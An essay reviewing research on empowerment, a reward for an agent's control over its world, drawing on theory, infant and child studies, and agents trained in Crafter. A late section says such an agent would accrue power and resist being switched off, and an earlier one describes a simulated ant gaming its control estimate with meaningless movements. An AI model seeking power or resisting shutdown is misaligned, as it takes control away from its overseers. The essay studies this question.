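*Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* (Schneider, Krug and colleagues, 2025) also argues that an agent trained first on empowerment should adapt faster on average, because it starts near the centre of all the behaviours it could adopt and no task requires it to change very much. But the geometry guarantees only that the *longest* distance to any behaviour is as short as possible. If most of the tasks people set lie close together at one edge, an agent that starts near that edge will usually have less to learn.

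### More control, less reward

The theorem gives a minimum benefit for each state, but it doesn't show that the state with more control is better. Ji and her co-authors give a counterexample with two starting points. From the first, the agent can reach two outcomes and always gets the one it intends. From the second, it can aim for any of three outcomes but gets the intended one only 77% of the time, and otherwise gets one of the other two.

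The first starting point has more control, 0.69 nats against 0.39. The second has the higher average reward, 0.95 against 0.80. However, part of that difference comes from the way the researchers scale rewards, because they treat the two starting points as separate worlds and spread the rewards more widely in the one with three outcomes. The last column of the table uses the same spread for both:

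| Starting point | Control | Average reward, original scaling | Average reward, same spread |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two outcomes, always as intended | 0.69 nats | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| Three outcomes, 77% as intended | 0.39 nats | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| Three outcomes, 80% as intended | 0.46 nats | 1.03 | 0.59 |

With the same spread, the reversal just fails at 77% but holds at 80%, so the researchers' conclusion stands.

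The reversal happens because errors reduce information much faster than they reduce reward. When an agent with three outcomes drops from 100% to 80% reliability, it loses 58% of its mutual information but only 30% of its average reward. An agent rewarded for empowerment will therefore tend to choose a few reliable options over a larger number of slightly unreliable ones, even when having more options would serve it better.

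Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated random environments and ranked the states in each one by empowerment and by a measure that rises with the average chance of reaching a goal. The rank correlation was 0.58, so if you pick two states from the same environment, the more empowered one also offers the better chance of success about 79% of the time. Empowerment is a useful guide in these worlds, where every outcome is a possible goal. The rankings by different measures agreed less in environments with more actions and outcomes.

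### Control over tiny differences

The guarantee does not hold in continuous worlds, where positions and angles can vary by any amount. Ji and her co-authors prove that an agent there can have unlimited empowerment and gain almost nothing from it.

A robot arm that can place the tip of a pen perfectly on any of 1,024 positions inside a circle with a radius of one millimetre has 10 bits of control. If the reward changes by at most one point per metre, the best position beats the worst by no more than 0.002 points, because the positions are at most two millimetres apart. A second robot that can only put a parcel on one of two shelves two metres apart has one bit of control, but its choice can be worth up to two points. Adding more positions inside the circle would give the first robot more bits, but its choice still couldn't be worth more than 0.002 points.

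The finite theorem avoids this problem by letting neighbouring states have unrelated rewards. Physical tasks usually tolerate small errors, so a cup slightly off its ideal position is still on the table. The counterexample shows that a robot can waste effort on precision, but some tasks need precision, such as fitting a key into a lock, where an error of a millimetre can mean failure.

Belikov describes the same difficulty from an engineer's point of view. If an agent's actions are continuous and nothing disturbs their effects, its empowerment may be infinite. He suggests limiting the range of the actions and adding artificial noise, so that an observer can't recover an action exactly from its result. This makes empowerment finite, but the designer has to choose how much noise to add. When the noise is small, halving it adds about one bit of empowerment, so the choice determines how small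 a difference the agent has reason to control.

This problem has already appeared in training. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji and colleagues trained a simulated ant to maximise empowerment over 42 variables, including its joint angles and position. In one version of the method, the ant and the network that estimated its control settled on tiny movements that produced a high estimate but did nothing meaningful. With a different version of the estimator, the ant learned to walk to the middle of its arena. The researchers judged success by the ant's distance from the middle as well as by the estimate, because a high estimate doesn't guarantee useful behaviour.

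### Control over things that don't matter

Even in a finite world, the guarantee depends on every state being equally likely to carry a reward. When some outcomes matter more than others, the guarantee shrinks and can fall to zero. *The Geometry of Empowerment* proves that, for any number of outcomes an agent can choose between, there are rewards that make its choice worthless. The proof uses rewards that rise and fall together across all these outcomes, so the outcomes may be valuable, but it makes no difference which one the agent picks.

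A delivery robot acting for itself can make the same mistake as the helper that preferred the useless switchboard. Suppose the robot can wait in one room, where it can set a display to any of 1,024 pictures, or in another, where it can open either of two doors that lead to different customers. If it maximises empowerment, it will wait by the display, which gives it 10 bits of control instead of one, even though every task it will get depends on which customer receives a parcel.

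Belikov calls a version of this "camping on a toy". An agent that finds a switch with many settings can earn a high reward for control by flipping it forever. It learns the switch quickly, and then its reward gives it no reason to learn anything else. Belikov compares this to people getting hooked on computer games, which offer many possible outcomes and immediate, predictable feedback.

A control reward does protect an agent from distractions that it *can't* affect, such as television static. Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016), in *Variational Intrinsic Control*, put two randomly moving objects into a four-room grid, and the agent reached the same level of empowerment as it did without them. In another test, the agent saw images of two handwritten digits and could change which digits appeared, but the handwriting was random. There were 60,000² possible pairs of images but only 100 pairs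 of digits, and the agent learned to control the equivalent of 99.5 of them. It had picked out the small part of the scene that depended on its actions. The same ability would lead it to Belikov's switch, because a control reward favors anything the agent can affect, whether or not the effect is worth anything.

Belikov doubts that any change to the agent will solve this, and proposes changing its surroundings instead, by giving it a limited supply of energy. When the supply ran low, the agent's movements would become less reliable and its empowerment would fall, so it would have to leave the switch and find somewhere to recharge. This should teach it to find energy and plan its trips, which are real abilities, but once recharged it would have every reason to go back to the switch.

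Belikov also suggests adding other agents that compete for the switch or make its effects harder to predict, but he sees how this could fail. The agents might divide the toys among themselves or become each other's toys. If one agent sends random messages and another answers each message with its own predictable reply, the first has full control over what it hears next, although neither has said anything useful. He offers these ideas as a research programme and reports no results from them.

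Ji and her co-authors took a more direct approach and chose which variables to include in empowerment, as they did with the inventory in Crafter. They put the ant in an arena with a soccer ball. When they defined empowerment over all 42 variables, the ant went to the middle of the arena and could ignore the ball. When they defined it over the ball's position alone, the ant went to the ball and learned to kick and dribble it in different directions.

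This works, but it weakens the AI Empowerment Hypothesis's claim that empowerment motivates an agent independently of any task. The ant became good with the ball because people had decided that the ball mattered. A learner that has to discover for itself what matters can't learn that from a reward for control.

### Influencing the world and being influenced by it

A competent agent also has to respond to what it observes. Abel and colleagues call this *plasticity*, and define it as the information that flows from an agent's observations to its actions. Empowerment is the information that flows from its actions to its observations. If Alice and Bob play poker and each observes only what the other does, Alice's empowerment over Bob equals Bob's plasticity toward Alice.

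Abel and his co-authors prove that an agent can't maximize its empowerment and its plasticity at the same time. Over any stretch of time, their sum has an upper limit, which depends on the number of possible actions and observations and on the length of the stretch. With two possible actions and two possible observations, the limit is about one bit per step. An agent that completely determines what it will see next learns nothing new by looking, so its observations can't influence what it does, while an agent whose actions only copy what it sees adds no information of its own to the world.

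They illustrate the trade-off with a mouse in a corridor of rooms, each with a light and a lever. A hidden coin toss normally sets the light. The lever has no effect in the first room, gains influence from room to room, and controls the light completely in the last. A mouse that stays in the last room and keeps pulling the lever has full control of the light but can't learn anything about the coin, so it will never notice if the coin gradually becomes biased. In the first room, it can track every change in the coin but has no control over the light.

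Abel et al. conclude that designers should balance plasticity and empowerment, because an agent needs plasticity to adapt and empowerment to influence its environment. The need for this balance is a serious objection to maximising control without limit, especially for an open-ended learner, which has to keep adapting.

Two limits make the trade-off less severe. It applies only within the same stretch of time, so an agent can alternate between watching and acting. It also restricts only effective empowerment, the control an agent exerts. An agent in the middle of a grid can keep its options open, and so its potential empowerment high, while it spends its time observing. However, a reward for potential empowerment could still keep the agent away from places where it has something to learn, because unpredictable places offer little control.

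Plasticity in this sense isn't the same as learning. A thermostat's observations determine what it does, but it never improves. *Artificial Agency Program* (2026) makes this point and recommends also measuring how much the agent changes internally, for example by counting its learning steps.

Maximising plasticity alone doesn't produce a competent agent, and neither does maximising control. In *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*, Lucas and Precup (2026) worked out how to maximise plasticity in small worlds. In a world with two states and two actions, their agent ended up with about 0.92 bits of plasticity, out of a possible 1, and no empowerment. They then let an agent choose between two rooms. In one, every action moved it to a random cell, and in the other it could go wherever it liked. It headed for the random room, where it had plenty to react to but no influence. An agent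 that maximised empowerment would prefer the other room. We can't tell from either preference which agent would do better at a task, and Lucas and Precup didn't test that.

### Having control without valuing it

A competent agent must *have* control. This is easy to confuse with a different claim, necessity, which holds that no learner can become generally competent without *valuing* control. Ruiz-Serra and his co-authors prove a minimum for the control an agent must have. If it can reach any of four separate goals 90% of the time, it must have at least 1.37 bits of empowerment. For 1,000 goals with the same reliability, the minimum is about 8.5 bits. They state the result for a person with a robot beside her, but the same reasoning applies to any agent whose goals affect the world only through its actions.

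An agent has to meet the same minimum however it gained its control, whether it trained only on task rewards or on empowerment. The benefit that Ji and her colleagues guarantee is also the same either way, because it depends on where the agent is and what skills it has. So these results don't support the claim that a learner must value control as an end.

An agent also needs only a limited amount of control to pursue a given set of goals. Ruiz-Serra and his co-authors point out that to pursue any one of 1,000 goals, an agent needs to send at most log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, through its actions. If the goals will never change, it needs no more control than that. If new goals may arise, some of the extra control could turn out to be useful, but a reward for empowerment doesn't distinguish the useful part from the rest.

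The advantage claim, that learners which value control do better in practice, is better supported. The evidence is good for worlds with a limited number of distinct outcomes, when nobody knows which of them will matter. Most real environments are continuous, and a few outcomes in them matter much more than the rest. There, the advantage depends on someone choosing the right variables and level of precision. A designer who does that gives the agent some of the information that a task reward would provide. But telling an agent that a ball matters is much easier than writing a separate reward for everything it might do with the ball, and a control reward may be most useful in cases like this.

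## What infants and children show

The simulated ant learned to play with a ball because its designers had decided that the ball mattered. Nobody makes that decision for infants, yet within a few years most children can open doors, build towers and persuade their parents to do things. If children learn these skills because they want control, engineers have some reason to copy the drive. But children may instead want particular things, or want to find out how the world works, and gain control as a result. In that case, they are general learners without a drive toward control.

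Most experiments can't separate these explanations. A child who pulls a string to hear music may enjoy making things happen, or she may just like the music. The informative cases are those where control brings the child nothing else she wants, or where she gives something up to have control.

### The pleasure of being a cause

Psychologists proposed a drive toward control long before computer scientists did. In the 1940s the leading theory of motivation was Clark Hull's, which explained behaviour as an effort to reduce uncomfortable states such as hunger and thirst. The psychology text *competence motivation* recounts that by the 1950s researchers were looking for motives that don't directly serve biological needs. In *Motivation reconsidered*, White (1959) proposed one such motive, *effectance motivation*. According to Harvard University's *Robert Winthrop White*, the paper treated competence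 as a fundamental human drive at a time when psychoanalysts concentrated on sex and aggression.

Ryan, Bradshaw and Deci (2019) trace the idea to Robert Woodworth, who wrote before White, in 1918, that some behaviour is connected simply to the "pleasure of being a cause". They say White thought that much of what people do is aimed at having effects on their surroundings.

This is closer to effective empowerment than to potential empowerment. An infant who shakes a rattle enjoys the control she is exerting at that moment. White's proposal doesn't require her to prefer places where she could do many other things, so even if he was right, it wouldn't follow that people are driven to keep their options open.

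### Kicking to move a mobile

The best-known experiments on infants' control use a mobile hung over a crib. *Choice responding in infants and preschoolers* (Cushing, 1987) reviews the early ones. In 1969 Carolyn Rovee and David Rovee ran a ribbon from the mobile to the ankle of two- and three-month-old infants, so that stronger kicking moved the mobile more. Within three minutes the infants were kicking twice as often, and within six minutes most had tripled their original rate. Infants whose mobile moved regardless of what they did showed no such increase. In a later experiment, the researchers made the mobile respond to whichever leg the infant had been using less, and all 13 infants switched legs.

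An infant who likes watching a moving mobile would do all of this without caring about control, but the researchers had other reasons to think that control itself was the reward. In some studies by John Watson and by Hanuš and Mechthild Papoušek, infants worked a mobile or a pattern of lights by turning their heads on a pressure-sensitive pillow. According to Yiu and colleagues, the infants kept turning their heads after they had stopped watching, apart from a quick glance to check that doing so still worked. Carolyn Rovee-Collier (the same researcher, ten years later) concluded that control "seems to have become the reward, rather than the specific consequences per se".

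Macmillan's *How Infants Learn About the Environment*, a textbook chapter, gives a different account of Papoušek's work. Four-month-olds quickly learned which movement turned on lights, but once they were good at it they lost interest and responded only occasionally. When Papoušek changed the required movement, they started again with a burst of activity. The lights hadn't changed, so the infants can't have been responding only to them.

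Both accounts count against the idea that infants were working just to see something pretty, but they suggest different motives. An agent with a permanent reward for control would keep turning on the lights, because the movement gives it the same control on the hundredth try as on the tenth. Infants who stop once they have mastered the movement, and start again when the rule changes, look more like learners who are rewarded for *gaining* control or who are curious about how the lights work. The experiment can't separate these two explanations, because each new rule gave the infants both something to learn and some control to regain.

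### Smiles and anger

Infants also seem to enjoy control. In Watson's experiments, two-month-olds smiled and cooed at a mobile that responded to their head movements. According to *Co-dependency of exchanged behaviors is a cue for agency attribution in 10-month-olds*, infants in a *yoked* comparison group did neither. Each of these infants saw the same display as a partner who controlled it, regardless of her own movements. Matching the displays matters because a mobile that an infant controls moves irregularly, and Cushing points out that irregular movement holds infants' attention better than regular movement even when nobody controls it.

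*Co-dependency of exchanged behaviors* offers another explanation for the smiles, which is that infants take a responsive object for something like another person. A two-month-old who coos at a mobile may be greeting it rather than enjoying control over it.

Losing control upsets infants. In an experiment that Macmillan describes, infants as young as two months learned to turn on a recording of the *Sesame Street* theme by pulling strings tied to their wrists, and looked angry when the researchers disconnected the strings. *A framework for infants’ emerging affect-cognition interface* treats such anger as a typical response to being unable to reach a goal, and the infants' goal could simply have been to hear the song. But Margaret Sullivan and Michael Lewis later had the experimenter turn on the recording as often as it had played before, so the four- and five-month-olds in their study lost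 control of the music without hearing less of it. These infants looked both angry and sad.

This is some of the best evidence that infants care about control apart from what it brings them. But Cushing notes that infants fuss over a display they can't control only if they used to control it. That pattern would make sense if control were rewarding, because infants can hardly miss something they have never had. It would also make sense if infants dislike it when an action that used to work suddenly fails.

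### Is it control at all?

Some developmental psychologists doubt that kicking at a mobile even shows that infants are in control of their movements. In *Infants in Control* (2025), Bednarski, Rothmaler and colleagues argue that ordinary reinforcement could produce the extra kicking even if infants can't adapt it to new circumstances. Infants often kick more just after someone disconnects the mobile, and some researchers think the infants are testing whether they have lost control. But an earlier experiment found that the increase wasn't specific to the leg that had moved the mobile. Bednarski and colleagues suggest that the infants may just be frustrated.

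Diprossimo, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Infant Vocal Behavior During Contingent Vocal Imitation and Its Interruption*, note that other researchers have simulated an agent with no model of cause and effect, and that its movements became more frequent, as infants' do. In their own experiment, 30 infants aged five to six months faced a toy monkey that repeated whatever sounds they made. The infants vocalised increasingly over three minutes, so they had learned the connection. When the experimenter switched the toy off, their vocalising seemed to rise and then fall, as it would if they were testing the connection, but this pattern was not statistically significant. Another 24 infants became too uncomfortable to finish, and the researchers left them out of the analysis. If some of them were upset because the toy had stopped responding, the results exclude the infants who cared most about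 getting a response.

Other experiments find more deliberate behaviour. Sloan, Jones and Kelso (2023), in *Meaning from movement and stillness*, repeated the mobile task and argue that reinforcement doesn't explain the results. They argue that an infant can discover abruptly that she is causing the movement, and that infants reach this discovery in different ways. Yiu and colleagues report that infants in this study alternated between kicking and lying still, which reduces how much the mobile moves but increases the infant's effective empowerment. Her actions carry no information about what the mobile will do if she kicks all the time, but they carry one bit if she kicks half the time and the mobile moves exactly when she kicks. However, an infant would also need to pause now and then to find out whether the mobile's movement depends on her.

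Bednarski and his co-authors tested eye movements, which infants can control long before they can control their hands. They showed 45 infants aged six to ten months a picture with objects in two opposite corners, then covered it with a plain colour. Wherever the infant looked, a small square of the cover vanished. The infants looked more at the corners where they had seen the objects, and changed where they looked when the objects were in the other two corners. So these infants had adaptable control, and they used it as a means of uncovering the interesting parts of the picture.

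### Offering children a choice

To test whether children value control, Cushing gave children aged 12 to 51 months a series of choices between two panels. Both showed slides of cartoon and storybook characters, but on one panel the slides depended on the child's pressing, while on the other they appeared regardless. The children had no preference for the panel they controlled, and they pressed both at about the same rate.

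Cushing didn't take this as proof that children are indifferent to control. The children may not have noticed the difference, especially since both panels could be pressed. A child who presses a panel and then sees a slide appear by itself may well believe she caused it. The result still matters because it comes from a direct test of preference, while much of the evidence from mobiles depends on interpreting infants' facial expressions.

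Animals have shown a preference in similar tests. Cushing describes a 1963 experiment by Glen Jensen in which 200 rats could eat free food from a cup or press a lever for the same food. Only one rat took all its food from the cup, and 44% of the rats earned more than half of theirs. Devendra Singh then varied how fast the free food arrived. Rats still got more of their food by working when the free food came 25% faster than they could earn it, but switched to the free food when it came 50% faster. Giving up food to press a lever is consistent with valuing control, though the rats may have liked pressing levers for some other reason. Pigeons in comparable experiments were mostly indifferent.

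### Early control and later learning

Control could matter to development even if infants don't seek it. In experiments that Watson published in 1971 and, with Craig Ramey, in 1972, two-month-olds spent ten minutes a day for two weeks under a mobile. One group could make the mobile turn, a second had a mobile that turned by itself, and a third had one that never moved. In a laboratory, Watson and Ramey then gave all the infants a mobile they could control. The first and third groups learned to work it, but the infants whose mobile had turned by itself did not, and they failed again six weeks later.

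Infants with the motionless mobile learned, even though they had no more practice at control than those whose mobile turned by itself. So the experiment is better evidence that *uncontrollable* events interfere with learning than that early control is necessary for it. An infant who has spent two weeks finding that nothing she does affects a mobile has less reason to try to move the next one.

In three experiments published in 1977, Neal Finkelstein and Ramey tested whether having control had benefits. The first involved ten infants aged six to ten months. Over four days, half of them pulled an arm cord to turn on music and a picture of a face, while the others got the music and pictures regardless of what they did. Before and after training, all ten infants tried a new task, pressing a panel to turn on coloured lights. Only the infants who had controlled the music improved significantly.

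Practice at control might just have made the infants more active, so Finkelstein and Ramey later used a task in which activity wasn't enough. One group had spent six weeks learning to produce sounds and pictures by vocalising, while a comparison group had no sounds or pictures. Both groups then got a lever that worked only at certain times, and only the infants who had experienced control learned when to press it. The mobile experiment had found no such advantage over infants who had nothing to control.

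Later and parallel work was less consistent:

| Experience without control | Effect on later learning |
| --- | --- |
| Newborns heard 15 minutes of singing that they couldn't affect | They failed to learn to turn on the singing by changing how they sucked, 4 to 24 hours later |
| Three-month-olds saw cartoons and heard music at home that they couldn't affect | They learned a new task as well as infants who had controlled the cartoons, and better than infants who had seen none |
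| Six- and seven-month-olds had three minutes of a display they couldn't affect | It seemed to help them learn to control the display straight afterwards |
| Three-month-olds saw a mobile that hung still, then tried to move the same mobile | They didn't learn, although infants who had seen a *different* motionless mobile did |

The last result, from a 1984 study by Marcia Gekoski and Jeffrey Fagen, is especially hard to reconcile with a simple account based on control, because Watson and Ramey's infants with a motionless mobile had learned without trouble. Perhaps the expectations an infant forms about a particular object matter more than how much control she has had overall. In a related result, Kodera found that infants who had spent time in a predictable environment later explored new toys more and familiar ones less.

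Being able to move around also seems to help. Macmillan describes a test in which eight-month-olds watched an adult hide a toy in one place several times and then in another. About 75% of infants who had been crawling for at least nine weeks looked in the right place. So did about 75% of those who couldn't crawl but had spent at least nine weeks in a baby walker at home. Only 13% of infants with neither experience succeeded. The infants in walkers hadn't become mobile through any special determination of their own, since somebody had put them there. What helped was probably the experience of moving, which is evidence for having control and not for wanting it. (Parents chose whether to use a walker, so the groups may have differed in other ways.)

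*Response-Contingent Stimulation as a Treatment for Developmental Failure in Infancy* describes a more extreme case, an eight-month-old girl with a severe developmental delay who learned to turn a mobile by kicking a pillow. Around the same time, she smiled at the mobile and at her mother for the first time. She went on to master three such tasks, using her arm, head and leg, but remained severely delayed. The study followed only one infant, so she might have started smiling anyway.

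Children with severe motor impairments from birth are an imperfect test of whether reasoning and language depend on control. A child who can't crawl or grasp still has ways to affect the world. She may be able to choose where to look, as the infants who uncovered pictures did, and to call for help. Diprossimo and colleagues cite estimates that caregivers respond to 30% to 50% of an infant's vocalisations. If a child with these impairments reasons and talks normally, she shows that a person can do so without much control over her limbs, but not that a person can do so without any control. If she has difficulties, they could come from the lack of control, from seeing fewer places and objects, or from the condition that impaired her movement. Neither outcome would show how much she *wants* control.

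### Three star machines

Older children can say what they prefer. Gopnik has argued that gaining control and learning about causes go together, and Yiu and her co-authors tested whether people look for control when they choose between unfamiliar machines. They showed 80 children aged five to ten and 120 adults three cartoon machines with slots of different sizes. Putting a star into a slot produced another star:

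- One machine always made the same size of star, whichever slot the star went into.
- Another made a big star from the big slot, a medium one from the medium slot and a small one from the small slot.
- The third made stars of all three sizes at random.

The researchers call these machines "controllable", "controllable and variable", and "variable". By the empowerment formula, a choice among three slots gives 1.58 bits of control over the second machine and zero over the other two, where the choice of slot makes no difference.

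The researchers then added an extra-small slot to every machine and asked participants to make an extra-small star. To do this, 46% of children and 81% of adults used the new slot on the machine whose slots controlled size. Participants also had to make hats of different sizes and light bulbs of different brightness, which meant guessing that the machines would work the same way on new objects. Both groups did better than chance.

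Finally, the researchers asked people which machine they would keep if they had to work to make new things, and which if they could just get more things to play with. Some of the shares below are calculated from the reported test statistics.

| Machine | Children, for work | Children, for play | Adults, for work | Adults, for play |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slot determines the size | 49% | 31% | 75% | 59% |
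| Always the same size | 31% | 34% | 18% | 21% |
| Random sizes | 20% | 35% | 7% | 20% |

The answers about work show that people recognise control and want it when they have something to make. But even a learner with no drive toward control would want it as a means, and would choose the machine that can make whatever the learner needs. The answers about play are a better test of whether people want control for itself. Children and adults were both more willing to take the random machine for play than for work. Adults still favoured the machine they could control, but children had no preference.

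The question about play was an imperfect test, too. It offered people more things to play with, so a child may have pictured the pile of stars rather than the machine. By then the participants had also seen 27 stars come out, and the slot that produced each one was still visible on the screen, so a child who likes working out how machines behave might have found the controllable one too easy to be fun.

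In a follow-up with 66 children and 60 adults, the slots on one machine controlled the star's size while its brightness varied at random, and the slots on another controlled brightness while size varied at random. When asked to make an extra-large star, 46% of children and 63% of adults chose the correct slot out of eight. About three quarters of the children picked the right machine to keep for making things bigger or brighter. So children can find the part of a complicated system that they control and ignore the rest, as the digit-learning agent in *Variational Intrinsic Control* did, though the researchers had told the children what to make.

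### Play that makes things harder

Yiu and colleagues suggest that empowerment naturally describes exploratory play, since infants vary what they do to an object and watch the results. This would explain why infants like rattles. Older children's play is harder to explain this way. In a 2020 review, *Play, curiosity, and cognition*, Junyi Chu and Laura Schulz point out that children at play often go to needless trouble to reach goals they have made up.

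A child might cross a room by hopping only on the red tiles. This rule gives her fewer places to step and a greater chance of failing than walking would. She wouldn't adopt it if she wanted to keep as many options as possible at every moment, or to reach the other side efficiently.

Someone who believes in a drive toward control could answer that the rule helps her learn to land on a chosen tile, which adds to what she can do later. That may be true, but it weakens the explanation, because nearly any play fits if giving up options counts as seeking control whenever it might lead to more control later. A more specific version would predict that children drop a made-up game once they have mastered it, as Papoušek's infants lost interest in the lights, and that they prefer games whose skills carry over to other activities.

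### People in video games

Video games let researchers measure how much control players gain as they make a long series of choices. In *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (2023), Franziska Brändle and colleagues studied *Little Alchemy*, a game in which players combine simple ingredients to create new ones. Players preferred to make things they could use to create many others, as an agent that maximises empowerment would.

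Players would also do this if they wanted to discover as many ingredients as possible, or wanted to make a particular one but didn't know how. In *Little Alchemy*, an ingredient with many uses helps with almost any aim. To show that players want options for their own sake, an experiment would have to offer them a versatile ingredient that they know they will never get to use.

In *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025) compared people with trained agents in Crafter, a richer game. Each game takes place in a different small world made of square cells, with trees, water, stone, animals and enemies. Players have to eat, drink and sleep, and if their health runs out they start again in a new world with nothing. The game records 22 achievements, many of which depend on earlier ones. For example, a player needs wood to build a table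 and a table to make a pickaxe. The researchers removed the five most advanced actions so that the rest would fit on a handheld controller.

They analysed 24 adults and 26 children aged eight and over, who played for up to 20 minutes. A short video explained the buttons, but nobody told the players what to aim for, and they saw no score. The researchers also trained three kinds of agents for a million steps each. One got a reward for approaching unfamiliar situations, another for visiting a wide variety of situations, and the third for staying alive and unlocking achievements. None got a reward for empowerment.

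For every player, Lidayan and her co-authors then calculated three quantities:

- *Entropy* measured how varied the player's situations were.
- *Information gain* measured how much new experience each episode added, with less credit for repeating the same action in the same situation.
- *Empowerment* measured how well different actions led to different results, added up over every situation the player had met.

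People who unlocked more achievements also had higher entropy and empowerment. Information gain didn't rise with achievement in the same way, perhaps because a player can gain a lot of information by trying actions that do nothing. Entropy rose quickly then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising steadily. The researchers suggest that variety may be a better guide early in exploration, and control later.

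This isn't good evidence that the players were trying to gain control, because success in Crafter raises measured empowerment by itself. Suppose that in each situation a player learns one action that changes something and one that doesn't, and that each situation adds one bit to her score. A player who stays near the starting trees and meets ten such situations scores 10 bits. Another who builds a table and a pickaxe meets new situations with each tool, and if she reaches thirty she scores 30 bits, even if she cared only about getting the pickaxe. The researchers also treated actions a player hadn't tried as having unpredictable results, so practice also raised the score.

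Many players probably started with goals of their own. Most had played a game like Minecraft before (77% of the children and 54% of the adults), so they would have known that pickaxes are worth making. Some children talked to themselves as they played, saying things like "I need meat!" Among the ten children who spoke enough to analyse, those who stated goals more often also unlocked more achievements (a correlation of 0.8). The sample is tiny, and the researchers call this part of the study exploratory, but the result is consistent with children pursuing one specific goal after another.

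The agents are a clearer example of this. Both those rewarded for achievements and those rewarded for approaching the unfamiliar ended up with more measured empowerment than the children. They gained a good deal of control over their world without being rewarded for it. They weren't better learners, though, since they needed over a hundred times as much experience as people to reach similar exploration scores.

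## What agents trained with and without a control reward have learned

Lidayan and her co-authors compared agents with people in the game Crafter, but none of those agents had a reward for empowerment. In 2026, Ji and colleagues trained agents in Crafter with a control reward and no reward for achievements. Until then, researchers had tried empowerment mostly in small grids and simple physical simulations, where there is little to gather, build or survive.

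### Using skills to estimate control

Exact empowerment is impractical to compute in Crafter. A program would have to find the best set of behaviours for every situation the agent might meet, and describing what the agent can observe in one situation takes 1,345 numbers. *Scaling Empowered Agents* avoids this computation by training two policies. One learns skills, and the other looks for places where many skills work.

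The skill policy receives a random label, z, and has to behave in a way that gives the label away. A classifier takes the state where the skill began, s₀, and a later state, s₊, and estimates how likely each label is. The skill policy's reward is

log₂ ( q(z | s₀, s₊) / p(z) )

where p(z) is the probability of the label before anyone sees the outcome, and q is the probability the classifier gives it afterwards. With eight equally likely skills, the reward is 3 bits if the classifier is certain of the right label, 2 bits if it has narrowed the choice to two, and zero if it has learned nothing. (In practice, the labels are directions in a 16-dimensional space, not a list of eight.)

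A common shortcut is to work backwards from the outcome to the action that led to it. Belikov explains that a model can learn to predict the action more easily than the next state, because there are usually far fewer actions that could have led from one state to another than states that could come next.

Averaged over all the labels, the reward gives a lower bound on the control available at s₀. That estimate then becomes the reward for the second policy. Training repeats the following cycle:

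1. The control-seeking policy plays the first 100 steps of a game.
2. The program picks a skill at random, and the skill policy plays up to 900 more steps from wherever the agent has got to.
3. The classifier trains on where the skills led, and the skill policy trains on the classifier's scores.
4. For each state the control-seeking policy visits, the program averages the expected scores of eight random skills. The policy trains on that average.

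Because the agent switches policies in the middle of the game, it learns skills in the places it reaches. When the researchers left out the switch and trained both policies from the start of the game, the control-seeking policy unlocked few achievements. The full method also worked on a simulated robot gripper with three blocks. The gripper moved behind the blocks and stayed there, then used its skills to knock them in different directions.

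### What the agents did in Crafter

After a billion steps of training, the agents consistently unlocked 7 to 8 of the game's 22 achievements. Ji and her co-authors report about 5.5 for the best earlier method that used only intrinsic rewards, with the same amount of training.

In one game, the control-seeking policy collected wood, built a table and made a wooden sword in its 100 steps. From there, different skills led the agent to make a pickaxe, plant a sapling, collect stone, build a furnace, sleep, or defeat an enemy. Early in training, agents also learned to surround themselves with plants and tables at night, when enemies appear, which the researchers call building a house. The pictures come from selected games, so they show that the agents could do this but not how often they did.

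Nobody rewarded any of these behaviours directly. The researchers also trained an agent that earned one point for every step it stayed alive. It learned to survive but not to make the more complex tools, so the toolmaking wasn't just a by-product of avoiding death.

The designers did give the agents one large hint. They computed control over only the inventory, which is 12 of the 1,345 numbers, to avoid rewarding precise control over health and hunger. This also brought the reward much closer to the achievements. Under Crafter's rules, 16 of the 22 achievements either add an item to the inventory or use one up, and the other six involve eating, drinking, sleeping and fighting. A curiosity reward computed over the same 12 numbers would be a fairer comparison, because it would separate the benefit of seeking control from the benefit of focusing on the inventory.

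The step count also makes the method look somewhat more efficient than it was. To train the classifier, the researchers copied the state of the game and tried further skills from the copy, which added about 0.9 simulated steps for every step they counted. A child or physical robot couldn't practice this way, because neither can return the world to an earlier state and try something else.

### How much of the result is due to control?

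The researchers didn't use the reward in the formula throughout training. The classifier first produces a raw score, which is higher the further a skill takes the agent in its own direction. To turn the raw score into an estimate of information, the program subtracts a correction based on how well other skills would fit the same outcome. The correction discourages exploration, so the researchers left it out for the first 30% of training, then phased it in until the 80% mark. They also tried the two simpler options:

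| Reward for the skill policy | Achievements | Does the score estimate control at the end? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw score throughout | More than 9 | No |
| Raw score first, correction phased in | 7 to 8 | Yes |
| Corrected score throughout | Far fewer | Yes |

The agents did best with the reward that had stopped measuring empowerment and worst with the one that measured it from the start. In another variant, with a different classifier, the empowerment estimate collapsed while the number of achievements stayed high. Some of the agents' success therefore came from the push to explore. The experiment shows that skill learning and a control reward can work well together in a large world, but it doesn't show that control matters most.

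### Why both sides can cite it

This is the best demonstration so far for people who think an open-ended learner must value its options. The agents gathered materials, made tools and defended themselves without any information about the game's achievements. Klyubin, Salge and their co-authors had predicted such behaviour for years, but had shown it only in very simple worlds.

People who consider the drive a hazard can point to the same list. Bostrom expected agents with almost any goal to seek resources, tools and survival as means. All three increase control, which this reward makes an end in itself. Ji and her co-authors describe the agents as accruing power and then spending it. They explain the agents' survival skills by noting that a dead agent controls nothing, and an agent with this reward would resist being switched off for the same reason. The Crafter agents had no off-switch and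 no people in their world, so the experiment doesn't show how they would treat either.

The result doesn't support the claim that a drive toward control is necessary for competence. In 2024, the researchers who introduced the fast version of Crafter used in these experiments reported that an ordinary agent rewarded for achievements earned about 90% of the maximum reward after a billion steps. It did better partly because it was trained on the same achievements used to score it. The argument for a control reward concerns tasks that nobody has set yet. *Scaling Empowered Agents* doesn't test those directly, because it counts what the agents did on their own and doesn't measure how quickly they could learn a new task afterwards.

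### Control compared with curiosity

The method behind the figure of 5.5 rewards almost the opposite of control. Mohamed, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Representations for Exploration*, reward an agent for being in situations whose futures are hard to predict. In the ideal case, the reward for taking action a in state s is

H(S₊ | s, a) + average of log₂ p(S₊)

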